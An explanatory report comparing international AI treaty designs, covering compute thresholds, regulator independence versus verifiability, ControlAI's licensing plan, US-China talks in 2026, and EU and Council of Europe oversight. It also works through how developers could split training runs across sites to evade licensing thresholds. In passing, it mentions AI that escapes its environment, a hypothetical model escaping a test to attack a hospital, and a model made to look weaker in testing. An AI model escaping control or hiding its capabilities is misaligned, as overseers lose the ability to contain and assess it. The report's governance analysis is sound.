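# International AI treaties: verification-first and independent-regulator designs compared

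## What the two designs are and how to compare them

An international AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on AI systems that could do serious harm beyond their own borders. The United States and China, which lead in AI, had no such agreement as of early December 2026. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several, which differ sharply over how to tell whether the parties comply. One approach relies on national regulators that are independent of their own governments. Another relies on evidence that foreigners can check themselves, with national regulators judged by how well they do the technical work.

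### What a treaty would limit, and why it would count computation

The most common target is the training run, in which software produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings using a very large body of data, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. A treaty could cap the size of these runs or require a licence above a certain size. It could also require each state to register its chips and accept a ceiling on their number. Or it could limit deployment, which covers both releasing a finished model and using it inside a company or an army. Some proposals would also limit research, because more efficient training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

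Some of these targets are easier to see than others. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a sizeable town and shows up on satellite images. But a finished model is a file that someone can copy onto a disk, and research may need little more than a few people and a whiteboard. A rule about computation can also apply before a dangerous model exists, because developers must plan the computation before training, while they cannot be sure what the model will be able to do until afterwards.

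The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A compute threshold is an amount or rate of computation above which a rule applies. For instance, the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

There are two ways to estimate how much computation a training run uses. The first is a common approximation for language models, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of adjustable settings (parameters) and D the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat under the European threshold of 10²⁵. The second, which requires knowing only the hardware and the running time, is to multiply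 the number of chips by their speed and by that time. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs at best roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that peak, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

The hardware estimate is more useful to an inspector, who can count chips and read electricity meters without seeing the model. This is why people often state a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance.

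Computation is still only an imperfect proxy for danger. Training methods improve, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. A developer can also split one run across several sites, each below the size that triggers a rule, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get much of its ability with much less computation. A treaty built on compute thresholds therefore needs somebody with the authority to lower them and the skill to notice when a developer is working around them. It also needs a way to find undeclared computation.

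### Independence, competence and verifiability

Who should do that work? Arguments about this tend to merge three properties that a regulator can have separately.

Independence concerns whom the regulator answers to. Formal independence is the protection the law provides, such as fixed terms of office and safeguards against dismissal. Actual independence is freedom from direction in practice, and a government can remove it without changing the law by choosing compliant appointees or underfunding the agency. Industry can also threaten a regulator's independence. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the companies or officials it should oversee.

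Technical competence is the ability to inspect, measure and account for the regulated activity, shown by results that outsiders can test. For AI, for example, staff would be able to tell from power and network records whether a cluster of chips is training a new model or serving customers.

Verifiability means that people outside the regulator, including foreign governments, can check what it reports. It overlaps with competence, because a regulator can prove its skill to outsiders only through results they can test. A secret weapons laboratory, however, may be highly skilled but have no means, or no wish, to demonstrate it.

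The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, was independent but failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud. The law gives its five commissioners fixed terms and allows no more than three to belong to one political party. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff's investment business, and its staff carried out three examinations and two investigations. Madoff had not made the trades he reported, but the staff never checked them with an independent party. When an industry regulator told enforcement staff that he had held no options positions on a certain date, they did not follow up. The agency's inspector general later found no evidence that senior officials had tried to steer the inquiries, so the failure was one of competence. Madoff's clients could not have caught the SEC's error from their account statements,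 because his own staff had made them up.

Arms control provides the reverse case, in which compliance could be verified but the body carrying it out was not independent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet rocket forces, which answered to the Soviet government, destroyed their own medium-range missiles. American inspectors observed the destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, so the United States did not need an independent Soviet regulator. Missiles are much easier to count than computations, however, and the example shows only that verifiability does not require independence.

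### Who checks whom

An independent-regulator design is a treaty enforced by national agencies that must make decisions without political or industry direction. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes licensing by agencies of this kind. A developer that wants to train a large model applies to the agency in its own country, which examines the plan, inspects the site, and grants or refuses a licence. Other countries see the text of the law, the agency's published decisions and perhaps its annual report. They have reason to believe these documents if the agency could have ruled against its own government and kept its powers. So the design assumes that each country has courts, a legislature or a press strong enough to protect an official who refuses something the government badly wants.

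A verification-first design is a treaty whose credibility rests on evidence of compliance that other parties or an international body can check. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, leans towards this design. National bodies may still license and inspect developers, but others check their reports against declared chip stocks, manufacturers' sales records, data from instruments inside data centres and the findings of foreign inspectors. Each state can also watch others without their consent through its national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence. If a suspicion remains, the treaty may allow a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The best-known precedent is the safeguards system, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks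 that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The verification-first design requires less of domestic institutions, because a government need not tolerate a rival authority at home. But the government must let foreigners see into some of its most valuable commercial and military facilities, and continue to do so after the first embarrassing finding. Many governments may find this harder to accept than a new agency.

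If a company trained a model at three times the permitted size in a data centre it had registered for serving customers, a capable national agency might catch it under either design. If the defence ministry had secretly ordered the training, other countries would learn of the breach under the independent-regulator design only if the agency found it, confronted the ministry and published its findings. Under the verification-first design, they might learn of it whatever the agency did, from records of power use that did not fit the data centre's declared purpose. This would be less likely if the ministry moved the work to an undeclared site, because inspectors would not know where to look.

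A treaty can combine the two designs. A national regulator is close to the companies and has legal powers that foreign inspectors lack, such as the power to seize records or to prosecute, so it can do the daily work while an international body checks samples of that work. The drafters would then have to settle whose finding prevails when the two disagree, for example if the regulator certifies a data centre and the international inspectors find a thousand chips missing.

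Many forms of oversight fit neither design, including the Trump administration's AI accord with six American technology companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. Each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of the following January. As described, the plan lets companies choose their own auditors, gives no regulator decision-making power, and shares no evidence with other countries.

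### Two questions for every arrangement

Evasion is a hidden breach of the rules, and analysis of any case should start with who is hiding it. When a firm cheats, its government may want to find out as much as anyone else does. But officials in a province that depends on a data centre for jobs and taxes have a motive to shield it, and the national government may then unknowingly pass false figures to its treaty partners. When the national government itself cheats, it controls the budget, the appointments and often the records of the body that should expose the breach.

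| Who cheats | What could reveal it in an independent-regulator design | What could reveal it in a verification-first design |
|---|---|---|
| A firm | Inspections by the national agency; whistleblowers | The same, plus mismatches between declarations and what foreign inspectors find |
| Local officials | National inspectors who do not depend on local staff or local data | Measurements that do not pass through local hands |
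| The national government | An agency, court or journalist willing to defy it | Foreign inspection, national technical means, records from chip suppliers abroad |

The other question concerns political variation, meaning differences in political institutions between treaty parties and changes within one of them over time. China's constitution calls Communist Party leadership the defining feature of the country's socialism. An agency free of political direction has no obvious place in such a system, even if its engineers are highly capable. In the United States, presidents and courts have long disputed how far any agency may be independent of the president, so a promise of independence is insecure there too.

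A new government can also undermine a verification-first treaty by expelling inspectors or leaving the treaty. Expulsion at least alerts the other parties on the day it happens. But a government can weaken a regulator for years, by cutting its budget and appointing a more compliant chair, before anyone abroad notices.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are not yet negotiating about either design. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they agreed to hold official talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). The first round took place in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

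Later that month Xi went to Washington, and the White House published the results in a fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a hotline may well prevent a panic, but the sender chooses what to report and the receiver is given no way to check it.

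On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would fall well short of sharing test results, but it could be useful groundwork, since two countries that measure models differently will struggle to agree that one of them has broken a limit.

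Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around a summit of Pacific economies. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump, by contrast, warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and VOA, the American state broadcaster, quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Back in Washington a day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say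 what these would contain, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply.

The most specific outcome concerns military operations. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major one, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the talks mentions this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be unusually hard to check, because most of the proof that an officer approved a strike is in that officer's own headquarters.

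None of these accounts mentions inspection, whether by a national agency, the other side or an international body. They also don't describe a November session of the dialogue separate from the presidents' meeting.

Meanwhile, the United States has been controlling computation on its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Export controls are attractive because they don't require China's consent, but they also complicate later verification. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, as it tries to build its own supply, and a treaty body could not use American firms' sales records to trace chips made in China.

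It is unclear how long any of this will last. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", and notes that Trump has two years left in office. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. American opinion on AI is also unsettled. VOA reported that in the same weeks Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A partner negotiating with Washington has to allow for either view prevailing.

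Mistrust would be a problem even for a well-made treaty. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied that no lead would be large enough. Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because the fear of a hidden Chinese advantage persists even though benchmarks have kept showing Chinese models months behind. Inspections and chip counts address that fear directly, which a Chinese regulator's assurances probably could not do. But if Qian is right that anxious people pick out evidence that confirms their worry, some of them would also discount a clean inspection report.

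## A Narrow Path: licensing by independent national regulators

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a plan to stop anyone building superintelligence (AI smarter than people across a general range of tasks) for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws and set up agencies at home. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing when states compete or defect. It also includes GUARD, a joint project to research how to keep powerful AI under control. Phase 2 covers the science needed to build such systems safely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder describes the plan as one for humanity to survive superintelligence "and thrive and flourish beyond that".

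Miotti had previously co-drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would begin with a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computation. *A Narrow Path* instead starts with national regulators, which have to work before any international body exists to check them. The plan calls for these regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". This phrase leaves unclear how much independence is adequate, but the briefs that ControlAI later wrote for politicians give some idea.

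### The licences and the powers behind them

ControlAI's main brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, has a general version and versions for the United States and Britain, all of which propose the same three licences. A developer needs a training licence for any model that will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and must submit a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down. A data centre or cloud provider operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s needs a compute licence, and must track its hardware and check who its customers are. A company that builds a product on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator would approve automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

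A Narrow Path would prohibit some AI systems regardless of their size. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, can escape its designated environment, or improves other AI. They also could not build a system without a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.

The ban on AI improving AI would be particularly hard to apply. In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI limits it to "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a programmer. But every current language model is produced this way, so a regulator would have to decide whether an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix some training code has broken the law. That much discretion would give companies good reason to lobby the regulator.

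AI developers would have good reason to fear a regulator under *A Narrow Path*. It could halt a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke licences, have teams fired, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model already in use. Cloud providers would also have to install shutdown mechanisms, but they might hesitate to use them because they would lose money each time.

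### What ControlAI means by independence

The American version of the brief would turn the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body founded in 2023, into a regulator outside the Commerce Department. It would be modelled on the SEC, including the limit on how many commissioners can come from the same party. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose the chair. On paper, this would make the regulator fairly independent. But in a footnote, ControlAI accepts that Congress might prefer to leave the institute in Commerce, move it to another department such as Energy, or create a coordinating body instead. ControlAI seems willing to give up some independence to get a licensing system.

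A president can also remove the regulator's independence. ControlAI sent the White House the same design on 14 March 2025, in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). Four days later, Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, another agency with a bipartisan panel and staggered terms.

In the British version, ControlAI calls the regulator independent and places it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The two can be compatible, since Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety, is sponsored by that department but makes its own decisions. The new regulator's independence would depend on whether a minister could intervene in a case, remove the board or cut the budget, and the brief does not specify any of these.

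The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* instead recommends making Britain's AI institute independent but giving it no regulatory powers. The institute would improve the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessors. This could produce better evidence, since companies may well be franker with testers who cannot punish them, but another body would have to act on that evidence.

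An independent regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the renamed American institute, must evaluate new models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the requirement would work only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to evaluate models on time. ControlAI's regulator would be stronger because it could refuse a licence, but if it were overworked, it could still fail by accepting developers' accounts of their own risks.

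In its comments to the White House, ControlAI recommends an international deal in which countries such as Britain, France and China accept American standards, impose equivalent regulations at home and pay a fair share of the cost of AI security. The comments don't mention inspection or any exchange of evidence. China would in effect be asked to create its own version of an American agency, and the United States would have to trust the Chinese agency.

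### Why a regulator has to see across sites

Under the thresholds in the brief, even an honest regulator could miss a training run split across several sites. A single site running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. Few developers would wait that long, and their model would be out of date before it was finished. Ten such sites working together would take only 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

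A site with a speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be small. ControlAI does not specify whether this figure is a data centre's theoretical peak or the speed it achieves in practice. If it is the peak, about 100 H100s would reach it, and they would fit into 13 standard eight-chip servers. Chips rarely reach their peak in training, so the table also gives times at 40 per cent of it.

| Sites pooled, each with about 100 H100s | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed | Time at 40 per cent of peak |
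|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 100 | 12 days | 29 days |

Slow connections between the sites would lengthen these times, perhaps considerably.

If each site stays at or just below 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, none of them needs a compute licence. The developer still needs a training licence because the whole run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer who wants to evade the rules won't apply for one. Each site manager sees a customer renting 100 chips for a few months, as a university or a start-up might. Because the site is unlicensed, the scheme doesn't require the manager to check who the customer is.

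The regulator needs information from sites below its own licensing threshold, or sales records that show where chips have gone. It also has to compare what it collects, because if ten shell companies rent from ten cloud providers, only someone with all ten contracts can notice that the same people are behind the companies.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a partial answer: regulate the company instead of the model. Rules could apply to any company whose total annual spending on AI research, or on computation, passes a threshold. A developer would then gain nothing by spreading its work over many sites. But the rules would not cover several companies that each stayed below the threshold and contributed a share of the computation.

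A run split across borders would be harder to detect. Suppose five of the ten sites are in one country and five in another. Even if both regulators were independent and well staffed, each would have jurisdiction over only half of the run, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. To detect the run, they would have to exchange customer records. Independence would not give either regulator access to the other's records, and confidentiality laws might prevent the exchange. Under *A Narrow Path*, this cooperation would have to wait for Phase 1 or a separate agreement.

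### Four objections from Chinese politics

In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, held a contest to find ways in which *A Narrow Path* could fail. One entry concluded that the plan offered states too few incentives to sign. Another argued that the plan would run into trouble in China because regulators lack independence, local governments shield firms, laboratories find loopholes, and the national government's own incentives may shift.

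Good evidence supports the claim about regulators. In 2003 China set up an electricity regulator meant to be independent of the power companies and the economic planners. The planners kept control over prices, and ten years later the government abolished the regulator and merged its functions into the national energy administration.

The essay's other main example, Ant Group, is less straightforward. Ant, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, was due to list its shares on 5 November 2020 in what would have been the largest stock market launch in history. Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in late October. Officials from four regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision personally.

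The regulators were not independent, but Ant had not captured them either. They had good reason to worry, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans and kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books. Many treaty partners would be glad to see a Chinese regulator stop an AI company so abruptly, but they could not count on it. Regulators had let Ant's lending grow for years before the leadership turned against the company, and they might be just as patient with an AI company that was in favour.

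Enforcement of China's AI rules follows a similar pattern. The essay cites *State of AI Safety in China* (2025), which describes enforcement as campaign-style and "selective and uneven". In a campaign, regulators crack down for a few months on whatever worries the leadership, then ease off. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025. In its first phase, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included services that had not registered and apps for making fake nude pictures.

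Those numbers are large, but they mostly concern what the public can see. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, which would include a model trained in secret. The CAC's record shows that it can police AI content when told to, but not whether it could find a large training run that a company wanted to hide.

For local governments, the essay relies on an analogy with air pollution, where officials under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. It gives no example of a province shielding an AI company in this way, but provinces do have a motive. Anhui strongly backs iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, has courted cloud computing centres. If a province did protect a data centre, Beijing could compare the province's reports with electricity meter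 readings, because the central government controls the grid companies that supply the power.

The essay begins its case that laboratories will find loopholes with the example of Pinduoduo, a shopping app. In 2023 security researchers found that versions of it exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. The essay partly blames weak oversight inside the company. That seems fair, but it is just as relevant that the researchers could download the app and take it apart, which nobody outside a laboratory can do with a training run.

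The essay also imagines a laboratory that trains several models below the threshold on grey-market chips, passes an audit and then merges the models into one far more capable system. This is technically doubtful. Developers routinely split one model across many chips, but this does not reduce the total computation, and merging separately trained models has not reliably produced a large jump in ability.

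A leading model can also fall below ControlAI's licensing threshold without any attempt at evasion. DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training compute is approximately six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek would therefore have needed no training licence.

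The last objection is that China's government may stop wanting to comply. While China depends on foreign chips and markets, it risks losing them if other countries catch it cheating. Once it can make enough advanced chips itself, it has less to lose, and it may decide that reaching a powerful AI system first is worth more than the treaty. The essay acknowledges that this also applies to the United States, which already has access to the best chips. That makes the objection weaker as an argument about China in particular, but a bigger problem for *A Narrow Path*, where Phase 1 is the only part that discusses the risk of states defecting.

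### What verification and competence would fix

The essay proposes requiring competence and verifiability instead of independence. It cites the precedent of Chinese civil nuclear power, where the national bodies sit within Party-led ministries and the IAEA also carries out inspections.

The remedy deals well with the regulator's lack of independence if some of the evidence comes from other sources. The essay describes how a regulator under pressure might begin with small concessions, such as under-reporting one training run or accepting a test in which the developer made a model look weaker than it was. A more skilled regulator could hide such concessions better, so its competence is reassuring only if foreign inspectors can take their own readings or repeat the test.

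Local shielding should also become harder, because inspectors from Beijing or abroad can bypass provincial officials. The essay suggests presenting some of these inspections as technical assistance. An international body would supply equipment, training and common procedures, and its staff would learn what was going on while they helped. Many governments would find this easier to accept than a clause implying that their local officials lie, though they would probably realise that the staff were also there to monitor them.

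The remedy works less well against loopholes. A competent agency would be much better at spotting pooled sites or false customers, but its inspectors can only verify compliance with the rule as written. If a company trains a dangerous model with a third of the permitted computation, inspectors with perfect records will still find no violation. The essay suggests logging snapshots of a model during training, checking records of the run and building security features into chips. Inspectors would then know more about what a company had trained, but they would still need a rule that made the model illegal.

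Verification can do little about a change in the national government's incentives. It can warn other countries that a party has begun to cheat, and the fear of discovery may deter some governments, but it cannot make compliance attractive to a government that has decided to leave. For that, the essay suggests sanctions, access to chips and markets, prestigious roles in international projects and a share in the profits of advanced AI. These are sensible suggestions, but an independent-regulator treaty could use all of them too.

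### Would Party supervision help?

The essay also proposes using the Communist Party's existing committees inside Chinese technology firms and research institutions. It argues that these committees could improve enforcement from the top down if their members supported the treaty. It cites research that associates Party members' involvement with more transparent food-safety regulation and more credible corporate governance. These are correlations in fields where the leadership wanted better results, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if the leadership wanted to keep a breach secret.

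Party supervision would probably help most against a company that was deceiving the Chinese government. Members of the company's Party committee may hear about an unlicensed project long before an inspector does, and they can report it through a channel that managers do not fully control. Even then, the effect would vary, because committee members in a private firm are often employees whose careers depend on the owners.

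It would help less against a province. The most powerful official in a Chinese province is its Party secretary, who is likely to want the data centre's jobs and taxes as much as anyone. An investigator sent by the central Party would be more useful than a local committee.

If the national leadership ordered the cheating, Party supervision would make things worse for other countries, because the committee in the laboratory would pass the order on and could help to keep it quiet. The leadership could use the same chain of command to enforce the treaty or to hide violations. A treaty could reasonably recognize Party supervision as a way for China to control its companies, but it should not count the Party's reports as independent evidence.

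### The case for keeping independence

Independence still has value in a country that can sustain it. Verification shows whether a company has kept a rule, but somebody has to write the rule first. If the industry persuades a regulator to set the threshold just above its next model, the chip counts and power records will correctly show that nobody has broken the treaty, and foreign inspectors will have nothing to report. Protection against capture therefore matters even in a verification-first design.

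There are already signs of the problem. The White House has considered a working group on how the government might review AI models before release. The Tech Policy Press commentary *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that the companies under review would help design the group, and that a review without consequences is hardly oversight.

Funding raises a similar concern, including for ControlAI's suggestion that its American regulator be funded through fees from the companies it regulates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded AI evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits ControlAI's regulator only partly, because a developer could not choose who licensed it the way a borrower could choose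 a rating agency. But a regulator that depends on fees would lose income whenever it refused an applicant or shut down a company, so it would need another source of money.

Public trust matters more here than in most areas of regulation, because ControlAI wants to forbid some systems before they have harmed anyone. People who lose a product, an investment or a job because of such a decision will want to know that the agency wasn't protecting a rival or a minister's friends. A foreign inspector's report would probably not convince them of that.

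An independent agency can also act against companies that its own government favours. In January 2019 Germany's competition authority prohibited a joint venture between two makers of industrial bearings, Miba and Zollern. The economics minister wanted it to go ahead and overruled the authority that August, but German law required him to follow a formal procedure and publish his reasons.

Treaty partners would find this visibility valuable. If an AI regulator refused a licence and a minister had to overrule it publicly, other countries would learn about the dispute without sending inspectors. But this only works if the developer applies for a licence, and a government planning a secret military model is unlikely to do so. ControlAI wants treaty partners to regulate "their own companies and governments", but its briefs don't explain how a national agency would get into a laboratory run by the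 country's defence ministry.

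## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Two existing instruments require governments to provide independent oversight of AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty open to countries on several continents, while the European Union's AI Act is a law that binds 27 states under one court. Both exclude military AI, so neither would give a regulator access to a defence ministry's laboratory. They are still good evidence of how much independence governments accept when they write the rules themselves, and of what oversight they then set up.

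### A convention that lets each party choose its overseer

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance (Council of Europe, 2024). This body must act "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources for the job.

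The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) allows for many kinds of independence in what looks like an independent-regulator design. One of its examples is an oversight unit embedded in a government body that supervises AI. A ministry could therefore house its own overseer, as long as the unit kept "a sufficient degree of distance" from the executive and the legislature. Countries with very different constitutions could accept such a broad standard. But when a party calls its overseer "independent", foreign governments can't tell from the word whether the overseer could defy a minister.

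The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Each party announces its choice in a declaration, which it can amend at any time. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, but Ukraine has chosen other measures. A country whose leading AI developers are private companies could probably comply by encouraging them to sign a code of conduct.

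The convention's exclusions remove much of what a treaty on dangerous AI would need to cover. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still be consistent with international law. This exemption applies whoever carries out the activities, so a company training a model for an intelligence agency could be exempt. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that escaped from a test and attacked a hospital's computers might meet that condition, but each party would decide this for itself.

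Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public bodies and companies. The conference can make non-binding recommendations, but it has no fixed timetable and no inspectors. If a government reported that its overseer had found no violations, the convention would give other parties no way to check the claim.

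The convention is also not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if the remaining four ratifications came in December, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

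China has not signed the convention and cannot yet, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the other countries that helped draft it may sign. Once the convention is in force, China could join by invitation if every party agreed. The United States signed under the Biden administration, but ratification seems unlikely under a president who opposes global AI regulation.

### What the AI Act requires of national regulators

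The AI Act is much more enforceable than the convention, because the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply it. Each state must name a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI products and penalises violations. It must also name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or medical devices.

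Article 70 requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It does not specify who appoints their heads, how a government may dismiss them, or whether a ministry may employ their staff. EU data protection law is stricter, requiring "complete independence" and forbidding regulators from taking instructions from anyone.

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found the majority behind schedule a week before the deadline. A Commission official then confirmed that some states had submitted names but most had not, according to *Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* (Dataconomy, 2025). Germany missed the deadline (Kroet, 2025). *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (ECO News, 2025) reported that Portugal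 had missed it too, and that weeks later the Commission had still not published its promised list of authorities.

The number of states that met the deadline is therefore hard to establish, but it was probably nine at most. By June 2026, more than ten months later, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both authorities, 12 that had partly done so and six that had named neither.

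The delay in appointing these authorities did less damage than it might have, because the EU has since postponed many of the rules they will enforce. The rules for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the late appointments were part of the reason for the postponement, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 in response to a consultation that had identified them as one of the bottlenecks. Two months earlier, in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), 31 civil society groups had accused the Commission of cheering on governments that missed their deadlines.

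Some regulators prepared anyway. Hamburg's data protection authority began training staff to test complex AI systems before Germany had given it any role under the Act. It may have been better able to oversee AI than regulators in some states that had met the deadline.

### How Poland's regulator lost its own staff

Poland is the only member state creating an entirely new institution as its sole market surveillance authority. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a paper from the Berlin policy institute interface, follows the plan through its successive drafts. The Ministry of Digital Affairs wanted a fully independent Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI, from its Polish initials). Under the September 2025 draft, a separate bureau would do the commission's daily work and have 100 staff by 2027. The plan would cost 448 million zloty (about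 €105 million) over ten years.

The ministry defended the expense by citing the duty of independence in Article 70 and arguing that Poland had too few AI specialists for several regulators to compete for them.

The finance ministry correctly objected that the AI Act did not require a new agency. It first suggested giving the work to a unit of the digital ministry, and later to the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then offered the government two versions of the law, one with the separate bureau and one without. The government chose the cheaper version, in which the digital ministry provides the commission's staff and technical support. The ten-year budget fell by 38 per cent to 278 million zloty.

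The drafters tried to compensate by guaranteeing in law that the chair, the members and the ministry employees working for them would be independent when supervising companies. An earlier version also gave the chair sole authority over personnel matters in the unit. By late February 2026, that power had gone back to the ministry's director general, who only has to "cooperate" with the chair.

Króliński explains in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that the commission's members include representatives of the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. They bring knowledge of particular industries. Their presence may also protect the commission a little, because different politicians appoint the leaders of these bodies and a new prime minister could not easily replace them all at once. Poland's prime minister appoints the heads of the competition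 and financial regulators, parliament appoints the head of the telecoms regulator, and parliament and the president each appoint some members of the broadcasting council.

The staff are more exposed to pressure than the members. Suppose the commission investigates an AI system that the digital ministry has bought. The members may be free to rule against the ministry, but the staff who gather the evidence depend on the ministry for their careers. Even without an improper order, they might be slow to ask awkward questions, and the members would then rule honestly on too little evidence.

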